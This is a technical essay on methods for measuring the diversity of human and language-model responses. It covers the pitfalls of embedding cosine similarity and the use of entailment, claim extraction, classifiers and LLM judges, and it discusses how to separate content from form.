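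A sentence embedding model reads the whole response, in order, and produces a single list. Most of these models learn by contrastive training. A developer collects pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a headline and its article, and feeds them to the model in batches. For each text, the model has to pick out the partner from the other texts in the batch. If s is cosine similarity and t is a small constant, the penalty for one text is

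penalty = −ln [ e^(s(partner)/t) / sum of e^(s/t) over all candidates ]

If t is 0.05, the partner scores 0.80 and three other candidates score 0.10 each, the partner has more than 99.999% of the sum. The penalty is then almost zero, so training on this text barely changes the model. The other candidates usually come from unrelated pairs, so the model can identify the partner from the topic alone. If one candidate is instead on the same topic but makes the opposite point, and scores 0.78, the partner's share falls to 0.60 and the penalty rises to 0.51, so training would push the text and that candidate apart. Developers include some difficult candidates like this, but random ones are much easier to collect.

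The resulting embeddings reflect whether two texts share a topic much better than whether they make the same point. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) give an example in *What and Whose Knowledge?* using a popular small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Adding "not" to the sentence "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" reverses its meaning, but the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.94. This is higher than the 0.805 between the original and a version that replaces "information theory" with "quantum theory".

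Thief and river would probably score high too. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Jiang and colleagues' model responses, using a language model to label the main idea of each response to 15 prompts. Pairs of responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt had a median cosine similarity of 0.70.

### Five ways to misread a cosine

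Cosines from different embedding models are on different scales. *emb-diversity* (2026), a paper on a measurement tool, reports that the mean pairwise distance of about 800 human essays is 0.825 with a model for meaning and 0.348 with a model for style. The paper warns against comparing these figures, which do not show that the essays vary more in meaning than in style. Patterns in the scores are often similar across models even though the values differ. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored 500 pairs of responses with three embedding models and found that each model's scores had largely the same rank correlations with the paper's other metrics. An investigator should choose one model in advance, use it for every population, and repeat the analysis with a second model.

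Some models place all their embeddings in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have high cosines. This happens because the embeddings all share a component. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every number gives (13, 14) and (14, 7), which have a cosine of 0.94. An investigator can detect the problem by scoring some unrelated texts first. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine of about 0.11 for responses to different prompts under OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so that model is not badly affected. A common remedy is to subtract the average embedding of a large collection of texts from each embedding. The investigator must subtract the same average for every population.

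A few dimensions can also dominate the cosine similarity. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, treat the cosine of two length-1 embeddings as a sum of contributions, one for each axis. For (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), the contributions are 0.64, 0 and 0, so the whole similarity comes from the first axis. If that axis mostly reflects punctuation or length, the cosine does too. They rotate the embeddings to make each axis easier to interpret, so a reader can see what two texts have in common.

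Word frequency has a similar unwanted effect. In a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the cosine fell by about 0.01 each time a word's frequency doubled. Two uses of a word a thousand times as common would therefore score about 0.10 lower, even though they also share a meaning. Pairs with the same form of the word scored 0.056 higher than pairs with different forms. These results are for single words, and the effect on whole responses may be smaller.

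Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and many ignore any text beyond it. This truncation is easy to overlook because the program usually gives no error. The default limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 words of English. Two long essays with the same opening but different conclusions could therefore score close to 1. To avoid this, the investigator can use a model with a higher limit or split the responses into passages.

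The most general objection comes from Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, who argue that cosine values can be arbitrary. They studied a simple kind of recommendation system, which predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the user's embedding by the item's, entry by entry, and adding up the products. Let a user be (2, 1) and two items (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the items' cosine is 0. Now multiply the items' first entries by 3 and divide their second entries by 3, and do the reverse to the user:

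- The user becomes (2/3, 3), and the items (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3).
- The predictions are still 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1.
- The items' cosine is now 80/82, or 0.98.

The system's predictions give no reason to prefer one version over the other. Steck and colleagues prove that one common training method leaves this rescaling arbitrary, while another gives a unique answer that may still not be the best measure of similarity. They expect similar problems in deep networks but do not prove that they occur. One remedy they suggest is to train a model directly on cosine similarity.

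Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that text embedding models already do this. He argues that if training holds every embedding to length 1, a rescaling like the one above would change those lengths. His proof misses some special cases. For example, a rescaling can turn (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) into (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length 1, but it raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of texts pointing in many directions, no such rescaling is likely to keep every length at 1, so his reply is convincing for sentence embeddings. But it doesn't follow, as he claims, that their cosines reflect genuine semantic relationships, because a cosine can be well defined and still mostly measure topic, as the Shannon example shows.

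### Where to draw the line

Researchers often choose a cosine threshold to decide whether two responses count as similar. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) show the effect of loosening this threshold. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with language models, then grouped the 8,011 opening messages by cosine distance and dropped groups whose messages all came from one person.

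| Largest distance for a link | Groups | Average size | Example of a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 154 | 3.66 | 14 versions of "Does God exist?" |
| 0.125 | 273 | 3.77 | 23 requests for a view on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, in various wordings |
| 0.2 | 419 | 4.08 | Five messages about Brexit, with different stances |

At 0.05, messages in a group differ mostly in capital letters and punctuation. At 0.2, one group of five messages includes both a question about whether Britain should rejoin the European Union and a statement that it should never have left. All five share a topic, but anyone counting opinions would want to separate them.

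Kirk and colleagues report that 1.92%, 3.41% and 5.23% of messages fall into groups at three thresholds, but these figures are the number of groups divided by the number of messages. Multiplying by the average group size gives the actual shares, about 7%, 13% and 21%. The choice of threshold can therefore triple the apparent amount of repetition.

Their method also links messages in chains. If A is within a cosine distance of 0.2 of B, and B is within 0.2 of C, all three join the same group. A distance of 0.2 is an angle of about 37 degrees, so A and C can be up to about 74 degrees apart, which is a cosine similarity of 0.28. Longer chains can connect messages that are even less similar.

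A distance of 0.2 is a similarity of 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used to report how often responses were alike, although they used a different embedding model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, 20% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8 when a language model labeled the ideas, and 32% did when clusters of embeddings defined them. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would exclude more of these pairs, but it would also exclude paraphrases and would still count the Shannon example and its negation as similar. The investigator should label a few hundred pairs by hand, using the study's own prompts and embedding model, and report how many pairs with different ideas the threshold accepts and how many with the same idea it rejects.

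### Matching sentences and testing entailment

For longer responses, one option is to embed each sentence separately and match it with the closest sentence in the other response. Suppose response X has two sentences and response Y has three, with these cosines:

| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| X2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The best matches for X's sentences average (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, and those for Y's average (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.57. Y's average is lower because its third sentence has no close match in X. A single embedding of the whole response would blur this detail. Sentence matching avoids most truncation, but it has the other faults of embeddings, and a shared stock opening still raises the similarity score. For the one-sentence metaphors, it gives the same result as embedding the whole response.

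Entailment is a stricter test. One text entails another if anybody who accepts the first must also accept the second. A model trained on labelled pairs of sentences estimates the probability of entailment, and two responses count as equivalent only if each entails the other. By this test, the statement about Shannon and its negation are different. The thief and river metaphors should be too, since neither follows from the other. Thief and pickpocket would probably also count as different, because a metaphor is not literally true and the model has little basis for deciding what follows from it. Adding detail to a response also makes it different. "Time is a thief that steals our days" entails "Time is a thief", but the reverse is false.

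Entailment therefore suits factual answers better than creative ones. Most pairs of creative answers, including thief and river, neither entail nor contradict each other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used an entailment measure on most of its 15 tasks but not on computer code, where entailment has no clear meaning. Readers also need to check whether a higher score means more diversity or less. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes its entailment-based score first as an average probability of contradiction, which would make higher values mean more diversity, and then in terms of entailment, with lower values meaning more diversity.

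Scores that group responses by entailment often disagree with scores based on wording. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that the correlations between them varied across datasets, and argues that this is expected if grouping captures meaning and the other scores capture wording. That may be true, but unreliable grouping would also produce weak and uneven correlations. Only a comparison with human judgments could show which explanation is right.

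### Training a classifier on human judgments

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of responses this way and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier to predict whether two responses are equivalent. On the other 100 pairs, the classifier did better than word overlap, BERTScore (which compares embeddings), and OpenAI models trained on the same labels.

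The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79% and the appendix as 71%, so it is unclear how much better than chance it did. With only 100 test pairs, an accuracy of 79% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the discrepancy is no larger than the uncertainty. At either accuracy, the classifier gets at least one pair in five wrong.

The classifier should treat "time is a thief" and "time is a river" as different, because someone who wants a metaphor gains from seeing both. It is harder to decide whether "time is a pickpocket" differs from "time is a thief". A poet might value the second image, but a teacher collecting different ideas about time would not. What counts as different depends on what the user wants, and the labels reflect what the researchers thought users would want. Someone studying how often models reuse character names would need a different classifier.

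To count the different responses, the program compares each new one with a randomly chosen member of each existing group and puts it in the first group that matches. The count can depend on chance. Suppose the classifier matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the responses arrive in the order A, B, C, then A and B form a group, and the program counts one group if it compares C with B but two if it compares C with A.

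A classifier may also fail on material unlike its training data. For mathematical problems, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a new classifier on models' worked solutions, and it was 89% accurate on 200 test examples.

### Extracting and matching claims

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and a single similarity score cannot show which ones it shares with another answer. Wright and colleagues therefore compare claims instead of whole responses. They collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics and processed them in three steps:

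1. Llama 3.1 70B read each response three sentences at a time and listed its claims about the topic, 70 million in all.
2. For each claim, an embedding model found the six most similar earlier claims. In a trial, 98.4% of the matches found among the ten nearest claims were among the nearest six.
3. An entailment model checked those six in both directions. A claim joined a group if it and a member of the group entailed each other, and otherwise started a new group.

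A separate program then broke up groups of more than 100 claims. Even with the shortcut in the second step, the study needed about 744 million entailment checks. Wright and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would have cost about $44,640, so they used a much smaller model.

They also grouped the same claims by cosine similarity alone, with settings that gave a similar number of groups, and had a language model assess both groupings.

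| | Two-way entailment | Cosine alone |
|---|---|---|
| How well the claims in a group belong together, out of 5 | 4.17 | 3.48 |
| Ungrouped claims that belonged in a group | 13.8% | 0.4% |

Cosine similarity merges claims that differ and so understates a population's diversity, while entailment separates claims that belong together and overstates it. Wright and colleagues prefer the entailment errors because they want each group to hold one piece of knowledge. They acknowledge that better settings might improve the cosine result. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, since two human annotators' scores for the same groups correlated at only 0.44 before they discussed their disagreements.

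A second comparison used the average cosine between whole responses, as Jiang and colleagues had. It fell by 0.2 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a change that is hard to interpret. By the claim-based measure, GPT-5's answers contained the equivalent of more than five times as many different claims as GPT-4o's. The claim-based measure also showed differences between small and large models, and between models with and without search results, that the cosines did not. Wright and colleagues conclude that embeddings give only a coarse signal. But they used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on responses of up to 2,100 word pieces. If they kept its default input limit, the cosines reflected only the opening of each long response, and a model that processed the whole text might have detected more differences.

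Claim matching is best for questions such as "What caused the French Revolution?", where the researcher wants to know which facts and explanations people will encounter. It is of little use for the metaphors, which make no factual claims.

### Language models as labellers and judges

A language model can instead name the main idea of each response, and two responses count as the same if their labels match. This takes one run per response rather than one per pair. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. The labels included "river" and "pickpocket", so this method would count a metaphor comparing time to a thief as different from one comparing it to a river. It would count thief and pickpocket as the same only if the labels were broad enough to cover both.

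Many responses do not fit one label. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those responses. In a separate analysis of 12 topics, the model had to assign each response one core idea and could not classify 20% of them. When the prompt asked for more original metaphors, that share rose to between 39% and 45%. Dropping these responses would remove the most data where the answers may be most varied, so an investigator should report how many there are.

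The other approach is to show the model two responses and ask whether they are equivalent. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses a prompt to have the model judge whether the second response would give the reader substantially new or different information. A capable model can recognise negation, paraphrase and metaphor, so it has a good chance of getting all three example answers right.

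Critics of language-model judges worry that they prefer text in their own style. Two of the three judges in Dong and Yakura's study favoured metaphors that used ideas from AI, although they were rating quality, not similarity. Even without such a preference, a judge could detect finer differences among texts of a familiar kind than among others. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* treats its judge's quality scores as supplementary because language-model judges have known problems with creative and value-laden tasks.

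Judges can also be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Wright and colleagues tried three prompts for extracting claims. A short request for a list of facts missed an average of 0.06 claims per passage, while a longer prompt with stricter rules missed 0.24, or 0.25 with examples added. The stricter prompts produced slightly more faithful claims, so no prompt was best on both measures, but the choice affects how many claims a study counts.

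There is also good evidence in favor of model judges. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people annotated 100 samples for quality and for features such as genre, tone and style. They agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the model judge agreed with their combined verdict 89.9% of the time. On the diversity features, the judge agreed with the combined verdict slightly more often than people agreed with each other, partly because a combined verdict is less noisy than one person's. *BenGER* tested for one kind of stylistic bias, favoring answers that reuse the reference solution's wording, and found that its judge gave these answers less credit than human graders did.

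Average scores from judges and embeddings also tend to agree. In *One Model, Many Modes*, the two methods' novelty scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 across 60 experimental conditions. Agreement was weaker for individual outputs, so a judge that ranks conditions well may still be unreliable for a particular pair.

A judge can agree with human labels on most pairs and still bias a comparison between people and models. Suppose 80% of pairs really differ in both populations. The judge mistakes 5% of the differing human pairs for duplicates, but 15% of the differing model pairs, and makes no other errors. It will report that 76% of human pairs differ and only 68% of model pairs, an eight-point gap even though the true rates are equal. With equal numbers of pairs from each population, its overall accuracy would still be 92%. The investigator should check the judge against human labels separately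 for each population, hide who wrote each response, present each pair in both orders, and repeat a sample with a reworded prompt.

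## Separating what is said from how it is said

Form can distort a similarity score in two ways. A shared opening or layout can make different ideas look alike, and varied wording can make one idea look like several, as with the four descriptions of a brick as a bed warmer. Embeddings are less prone to the second error than word counts are, but they can make both. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that writing style, as well as topic, affects how spread out embeddings are.

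A simplified embedding shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 70% of each embedding's squared length comes from content and 30% from form, and the two parts lie at right angles. Then

cosine = 0.7 × content similarity + 0.3 × form similarity

With invented similarities, both errors appear:

- People and models have the same average content similarity, 0.40, but form similarity is 0.20 among people and 0.90 among models. People score 0.34 and models 0.55, so form alone creates a gap of 0.21.
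- One population repeats a single idea (content 1.0) in unrelated wordings (form 0) and scores 0.70. Another gives fairly different ideas (0.6) in one fixed format (1.0) and scores 0.72. The population with one idea looks slightly more diverse.

Real embeddings do not separate content from form this neatly. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, model an embedding as the sum of content, known nuisances such as source or language, unknown nuisances, and noise. Multiplying two such sums also produces terms that mix one text's content with the other's form.

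### Tevet and Berant's experiment

The two sets of replies about the missed twenty minutes come from an experiment by Tevet and Berant, in which the wording varied in both sets but the content varied in only one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content and structure as different as they could, then chose one response and rephrased it five times, preserving its content. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher than the second.

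Tevet and Berant used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing three words of film dialogue. For each task, they collected 100 sets of each kind and calculated the rank correlation between each diversity score and the kind of set. With two equal groups, even a score that separated them perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.87, unless it gave many sets the same value.

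| | Story endings | Replies | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, original sets | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT, original sets | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| People's ratings, original sets | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Distinct n-grams, balanced sets | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Sentence-BERT, balanced sets | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| People's ratings, balanced sets | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

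Distinct n-grams is the number of different n-grams in a set divided by the total number. It did better than chance on the original sets because people who rephrase a sentence tend to reuse some of its words. To remove this clue, Tevet and Berant sorted a larger collection of 6,000 sets by their distinct n-gram scores, divided them into groups of 40, and kept equal numbers of both kinds from each group. This left 3,000 balanced sets, and the lower half of the table covers a random sample of them. On this sample, the n-gram score is almost useless, while Sentence-BERT still works fairly well and people do even better. The balancing equalises only the distinct n-gram scores, so the two kinds of set may still differ in length or tone.

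In the experiment, asking people to rate the diversity of a whole set of responses worked better than averaging their ratings of every pair, and cost about a third as much. In pilot studies, people gave diverse sets low ratings when the writing was poor, so in the final questionnaire they first rated the quality of one response and were then told to ignore quality.

Tevet and Berant then applied the same scores to responses that two models, MASS and GPT-2, generated at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Distinct n-grams had the highest rank correlations with temperature, at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for Sentence-BERT and 0.69 to 0.81 for people's ratings. They concluded that temperature and similar settings mostly change form. This evidence is indirect, because every score rose with temperature and a rank correlation shows how steadily a score rises but not how far. Some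 of the extra variety was also nonsense, such as "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Both models are now old, so the result is more useful as a warning against mistaking varied wording for varied ideas than as a description of current chatbots.

### The same test with paraphrases

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer models. Each model wrote four sentences containing a few given words, such as "dog", "park" and "walk". The researchers then replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others, or shuffled the words within each sentence. The table gives average diversity scores, multiplied by 100, for GPT-4-turbo's sentences.

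| Set of four sentences | Difference in three-word phrases | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate sentences | 79.5 | 26.8 |
| Three separate sentences and a paraphrase of one | 73.4 | 22.0 |
| Two separate sentences and a paraphrase of each | 64.2 | 20.0 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it, and another sentence | 63.3 | 17.5 |
| Four separate sentences with their words shuffled | 96.8 | 27.6 |

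The fourth row shows roughly how much paraphrasing raises each score. Three of the six pairs in such a set contain two versions of the same sentence. If the other three pairs differ as much as the separate sentences in the first row, the pairs of versions must have an average cosine distance of 2 × 17.5 − 26.8 = 8.2 and an average phrase score of 2 × 63.3 − 79.5 = 47.1. A paraphrase therefore counts as about 31% of a new sentence with embeddings and 59% with phrases. Ideally, it would count as 0%. Shuffling the words hardly affects the cosine distance but raises the phrase score a lot.

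Zhang and colleagues also checked how often each score matched GPT-4o's choice of the more diverse of two sets. For GPT-4-turbo's sentences, cosine distance matched it 76.9% of the time and the phrase score 48.4%. But on well-formed sentences the two were almost equal, at 72.3% and 73.5%, so cosine distance's overall advantage came from nonsensical and shuffled sentences. On well-formed sentences from the other two models, cosine distance led by three and eight points. GPT-4o's choices are an imperfect standard, since they matched those of five human judges 80.6% of the time on average.

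### How much length can matter

People and models often write responses of very different lengths, and length alone can change the cosine similarity between texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a sentence embedding model, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With all-mpnet-base-v2, another sentence embedding model, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

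An effect like this can produce a false finding. In an earlier study, Liu found that comments by conservatives on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend. The comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Similarity had been falling along with length, so when both levelled off, the statistical model estimated a jump in similarity relative to the earlier decline. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers instead grew longer after ChatGPT appeared, and similarity rose as if their content had converged.

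Not every embedding model has this problem. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 texts, found that no single embedding dimension had a correlation above 0.45 with relative length, and concluded that length was unlikely to shift the cosine much. Many weak correlations could still add up, so a more direct check is to cut some of the study's own responses to several lengths, as Liu and Shu did. Lists and headings may matter less than length, since *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that embedding similarity had little relation to whether two responses shared them.

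### Controlling form during collection

The simplest remedy is to specify the format in the prompt, for example "Answer in one plain sentence of 15 to 25 words". This removes the most obvious differences but leaves many others. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of four models had written a response, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary responses, 93.0% when the prompt limited them to one paragraph of 100 words, and 91.4% when the prompt banned lists, bold text and other formatting.

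An instruction about format can also change the content of an answer. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers, either normally or in JSON, a data format that programs use. When models were asked to pick a word, "serendipity" made up 41% of normal answers and 64% of JSON answers, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 always answered cerulean in JSON and never in ordinary chat. Across all 31 prompts, JSON made answers more alike on average, while asking for the answer in square brackets made them slightly more varied. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that wrapping an instruction in a chat template, the standard markup around a user's message, made responses less diverse.

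An investigator should therefore avoid data formats and also collect a smaller sample without the format instruction. If different ideas are most common in that sample, the instruction has affected content as well as form. One-word answers, which Wenger and Kenett used as a control, nearly eliminate variation in form but leave little room for ideas.

### Matching lengths

If responses already differ in length, the investigator can limit comparisons to those of similar length. Liu and Shu divided comments into five bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, calculated the average similarity within each band, and weighted the five averages equally.

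In an invented example, responses fall into two length bands, short and long. In both populations, similarity is 0.40 between two short responses, 0.60 between two long ones, and 0.50 between a short one and a long one. Short responses make up 80% of people's responses, and long responses make up 80% of models'.

- People: 0.64 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.44
- Models: 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.56

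The models appear more alike by 0.12, but within each band there is no difference at all.

Matching responses by length shrinks the sample, and some length bands may contain hardly any responses from one population. It can also hide a real difference, since an answer may be longer because it contains more ideas. Cutting every response to the same number of words is easier but worse, because the opening of a chatbot's answer may be mostly greeting.

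### Cleaning and rewriting the text

Stock openings are easy to find. Sun and colleagues report that ChatGPT often began with "certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "according to the text". A classifier that read only the first word of a response, or part of that word, could identify which of five models had written the response about half the time. The investigator can list the phrases that most often open or close responses and contain no part of an answer, then delete them from the responses of both populations. Choosing the phrases takes some judgment, so the published report should include the list.

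Some researchers also delete function words such as "the", "of" and "without", which mostly carry grammar. But "a life of work" and "a life without work" then both become "life work". *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) notes that function words sometimes carry content. Deleting them is reasonable for word counts but risky for sentence embeddings, because the embedding model learned from whole sentences. Deleting function words also leaves each writer's choice of other words unchanged. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each response, their classifier still identified which model wrote it 88.9% of the time.

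A more thorough approach is to have a language model rewrite every response in the same plain style, with instructions to add and omit nothing. The rewriter should not be one of the models in the study, and it should not be told who wrote each response. Even so, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which model had written a response 91.4% of the time after GPT-4o mini paraphrased the responses, and 91.8% after it translated them into Chinese. They take this as a sign that the models differ in meaning as well as style. They may be right, but the classifier could also have used the order of points and the amount of detail, which a paraphrase preserves.

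Rewriting can also make content more alike. If a person writes something odd, the rewriter may replace it with a more familiar idea, which would affect people's answers more than models'. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) checked its rewritten texts by comparing their embeddings with those of the originals and having four of its authors rate 20 pairs for meaning. The average rating was an encouraging 2.97 out of 3, but even if all 20 pairs were perfect, as many as one rewrite in seven could be faulty. A better check would use at least 100 pairs from each population and raters who don't know the aim of the study.

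### Reducing responses to ideas

Extracting claims, as Wright and colleagues did, also removes much of the form, and the same approach works for opinions. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, needed to compare single answers with group discussions, in which remarks such as "I agree with your point" would have affected the embeddings. A model therefore turned each response into separate, self-contained opinions, leaving out facts, practical advice, hedging and descriptions of the speaker. Yao made three checks:

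- Repeating the extraction three times gave nearly the same opinions, with an average overlap of 0.948 out of 1.
- Human annotators judged 98.2% of 398 extracted opinions to be correct.
- A different extraction model ranked the experimental conditions almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.986 on 20 questions.

The second check would not reveal opinions that the extractor missed. If the extractor misses more opinions in rambling human answers than in well-organised model answers, people will appear to have fewer opinions than they do.

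Extraction also changes what the average distance means. Suppose ten models all give the same five reasons. Extraction produces 50 ideas, which form 1,225 pairs, and only 225 of these pairs contain the same reason twice. The other 82% count as different, even though all ten answers have the same content. Excluding pairs from the same answer only lowers this to 80% (900 of 1,125). It is better to match each idea to the closest one in the other answer, as in sentence matching, which would correctly give a distance of 0.

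The more a method condenses a response, the more it removes of both form and content. After GPT-4o mini had summarised each response in a paragraph, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of five models had written the original only 58.1% of the time, though guessing would have given 20%. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had a model summarise each story in one word. With summaries that short, two stories about betrayal may count as the same even if one is about a marriage and the other about a spy.

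### Statistical corrections

Liu and Shu estimated the effect of length with a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random comment of about the same length from the whole collection, which preserved each group's lengths but removed everything else that distinguished the groups. The placebo data reproduced 81% of the original difference. If the same test on human and model responses gave a real gap of 0.10 and a placebo gap of 0.04, it would suggest that length explains about 40% of the real gap. The test works only if the two groups' response lengths overlap. If models wrote nearly all the long responses, nearly all the replacements for those responses would also come from models, and the placebo gap would include the effect of shared content.

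Word counts need a correction of their own, because longer texts repeat more words and so have a lower share of distinct ones. A version that *Beyond Surface Alignment* uses divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws:

adjusted score = different n-grams / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here V is the number of possible n-grams and C is the total number in the response set. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 random words should include about 95 different ones, and 1,000 random words about 632. The unadjusted scores are 0.95 and 0.63, but both adjusted scores are 1. The adjustment has almost no effect for phrases, however. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, so the formula predicts hardly any repeats in a few thousand words, but real writers often repeat phrases.

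Another option is to remove unwanted information, such as a text's source or language, from the embeddings. Fan and colleagues labelled each text with its source or language, then removed the directions that a linear classifier could use to tell the labels apart, changing the embeddings as little as possible. In one multilingual search, the right match came first for 83% of texts, up from 18%. They warn that the method can distort content correlated with the information being removed.

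In a diversity study, the label to remove is a feature of form, such as whether a response contains a list. Removing the label "person or model" would be a serious mistake because it gives both populations the same average embedding. In a large population, the average dot product between responses is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. Without rescaling, people and models would therefore get nearly the same similarity score, even if one group's responses were much more varied than the other's.

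Removal may also be incomplete. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, found that when a linear classifier could do little better than guess the nuisance, a more flexible one could sometimes still recover it. Stronger removal did not always improve how well the embeddings matched texts by meaning. An investigator therefore has to test separately whether the nuisance is gone and whether the meaning remains.

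Subtracting the average embedding, the usual remedy for embeddings in a narrow cone, can reverse a result. Liu and Shu re-embedded Doshi and Hauser's stories with three models, and the original result held with all three: stories by writers with one AI idea were more alike than unaided ones. After they subtracted the overall average and rescaled each embedding to length 1, the aided stories looked less alike than the unaided ones, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

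Taking the cosine after subtracting the average can make closer stories look less similar, because rescaling magnifies small differences. In an invented example, two aided stories differ from the average by (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), while two unaided stories differ by (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6). The aided stories are closer together, with a squared distance of 0.02 compared with 0.18, but their cosine after subtraction is 0, compared with 0.36/0.45 = 0.80 for the unaided pair. Squared distance without rescaling avoids the problem, since subtracting the same vector from every embedding does not change the distances between them.

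### Measuring form separately

An investigator can measure form instead of removing it, using a style embedding from a model trained to place texts with similar style close together whatever their topic. *emb-diversity* compared its human essays with about 800 that language models wrote on the same topics. The models' essays were on average 0.824 apart in meaning, almost the same as the human essays at 0.825, but only 0.089 apart in style, compared with 0.348 for the human essays.

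The style result is striking, but the equal scores for meaning are weak evidence that the models had as many ideas. The calculation pooled essays from all the topics, so most pairs probably differed in topic, which could have hidden similarities between essays on the same topic. Calculating the distances separately for each prompt would avoid this problem.

Style embeddings can also capture content, a weakness *StyleDistance* (2024) calls "content leakage". Developers often train them on texts by the same author, and authors tend to return to the same subjects, so the model partly learns topics. *StyleDistance* reduces this by training on artificial pairs that express similar content in different styles, covering 40 features of style. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* tests whether a model places a sentence closer to one with the same style but different content, as a good style model should,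 or to one with the same content but a different style.

### A two-way check before trusting a score

A similar test works for measures of content. The test starts with several copies of one response, which have a similarity of 1. Rewording the copies should barely lower the similarity, while changing the idea and keeping the sentence frame should lower it a lot.

1. Choose about 30 responses from each population and write several paraphrases of each. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) had ChatGPT produce loose paraphrases with a different sentence structure, then kept only pairs with a word overlap below 0.65.
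2. Put about 30 different ideas into one sentence frame, such as "Time is a ___ that ___ our days." Use a second frame that is typical of the other population.
3. Have people confirm that the paraphrases preserve the idea and the framed sentences change it.
4. Score both groups, along with some responses that differ in both idea and wording.

The average similarities below are invented.

| Instrument | One idea, different wordings | Different ideas, one frame | Different ideas and wordings |
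|---|---|---|---|
| Shared phrases | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Idea labels from a language model | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A measure of content should fall more when the idea changes than when only the wording does. The phrase score fails this test because rewording lowers it by 0.90 and a new idea lowers it by only 0.25. The labels pass easily, with a fall of 0.05 for rewording and 0.92 for a new idea. The embeddings pass narrowly, with falls of 0.20 and 0.30, but the shared frame still adds 0.35 to their similarity. Embeddings would therefore be safe for comparing two populations that write in similar ways, but not for comparing free-form human answers with answers from models that all use one template.

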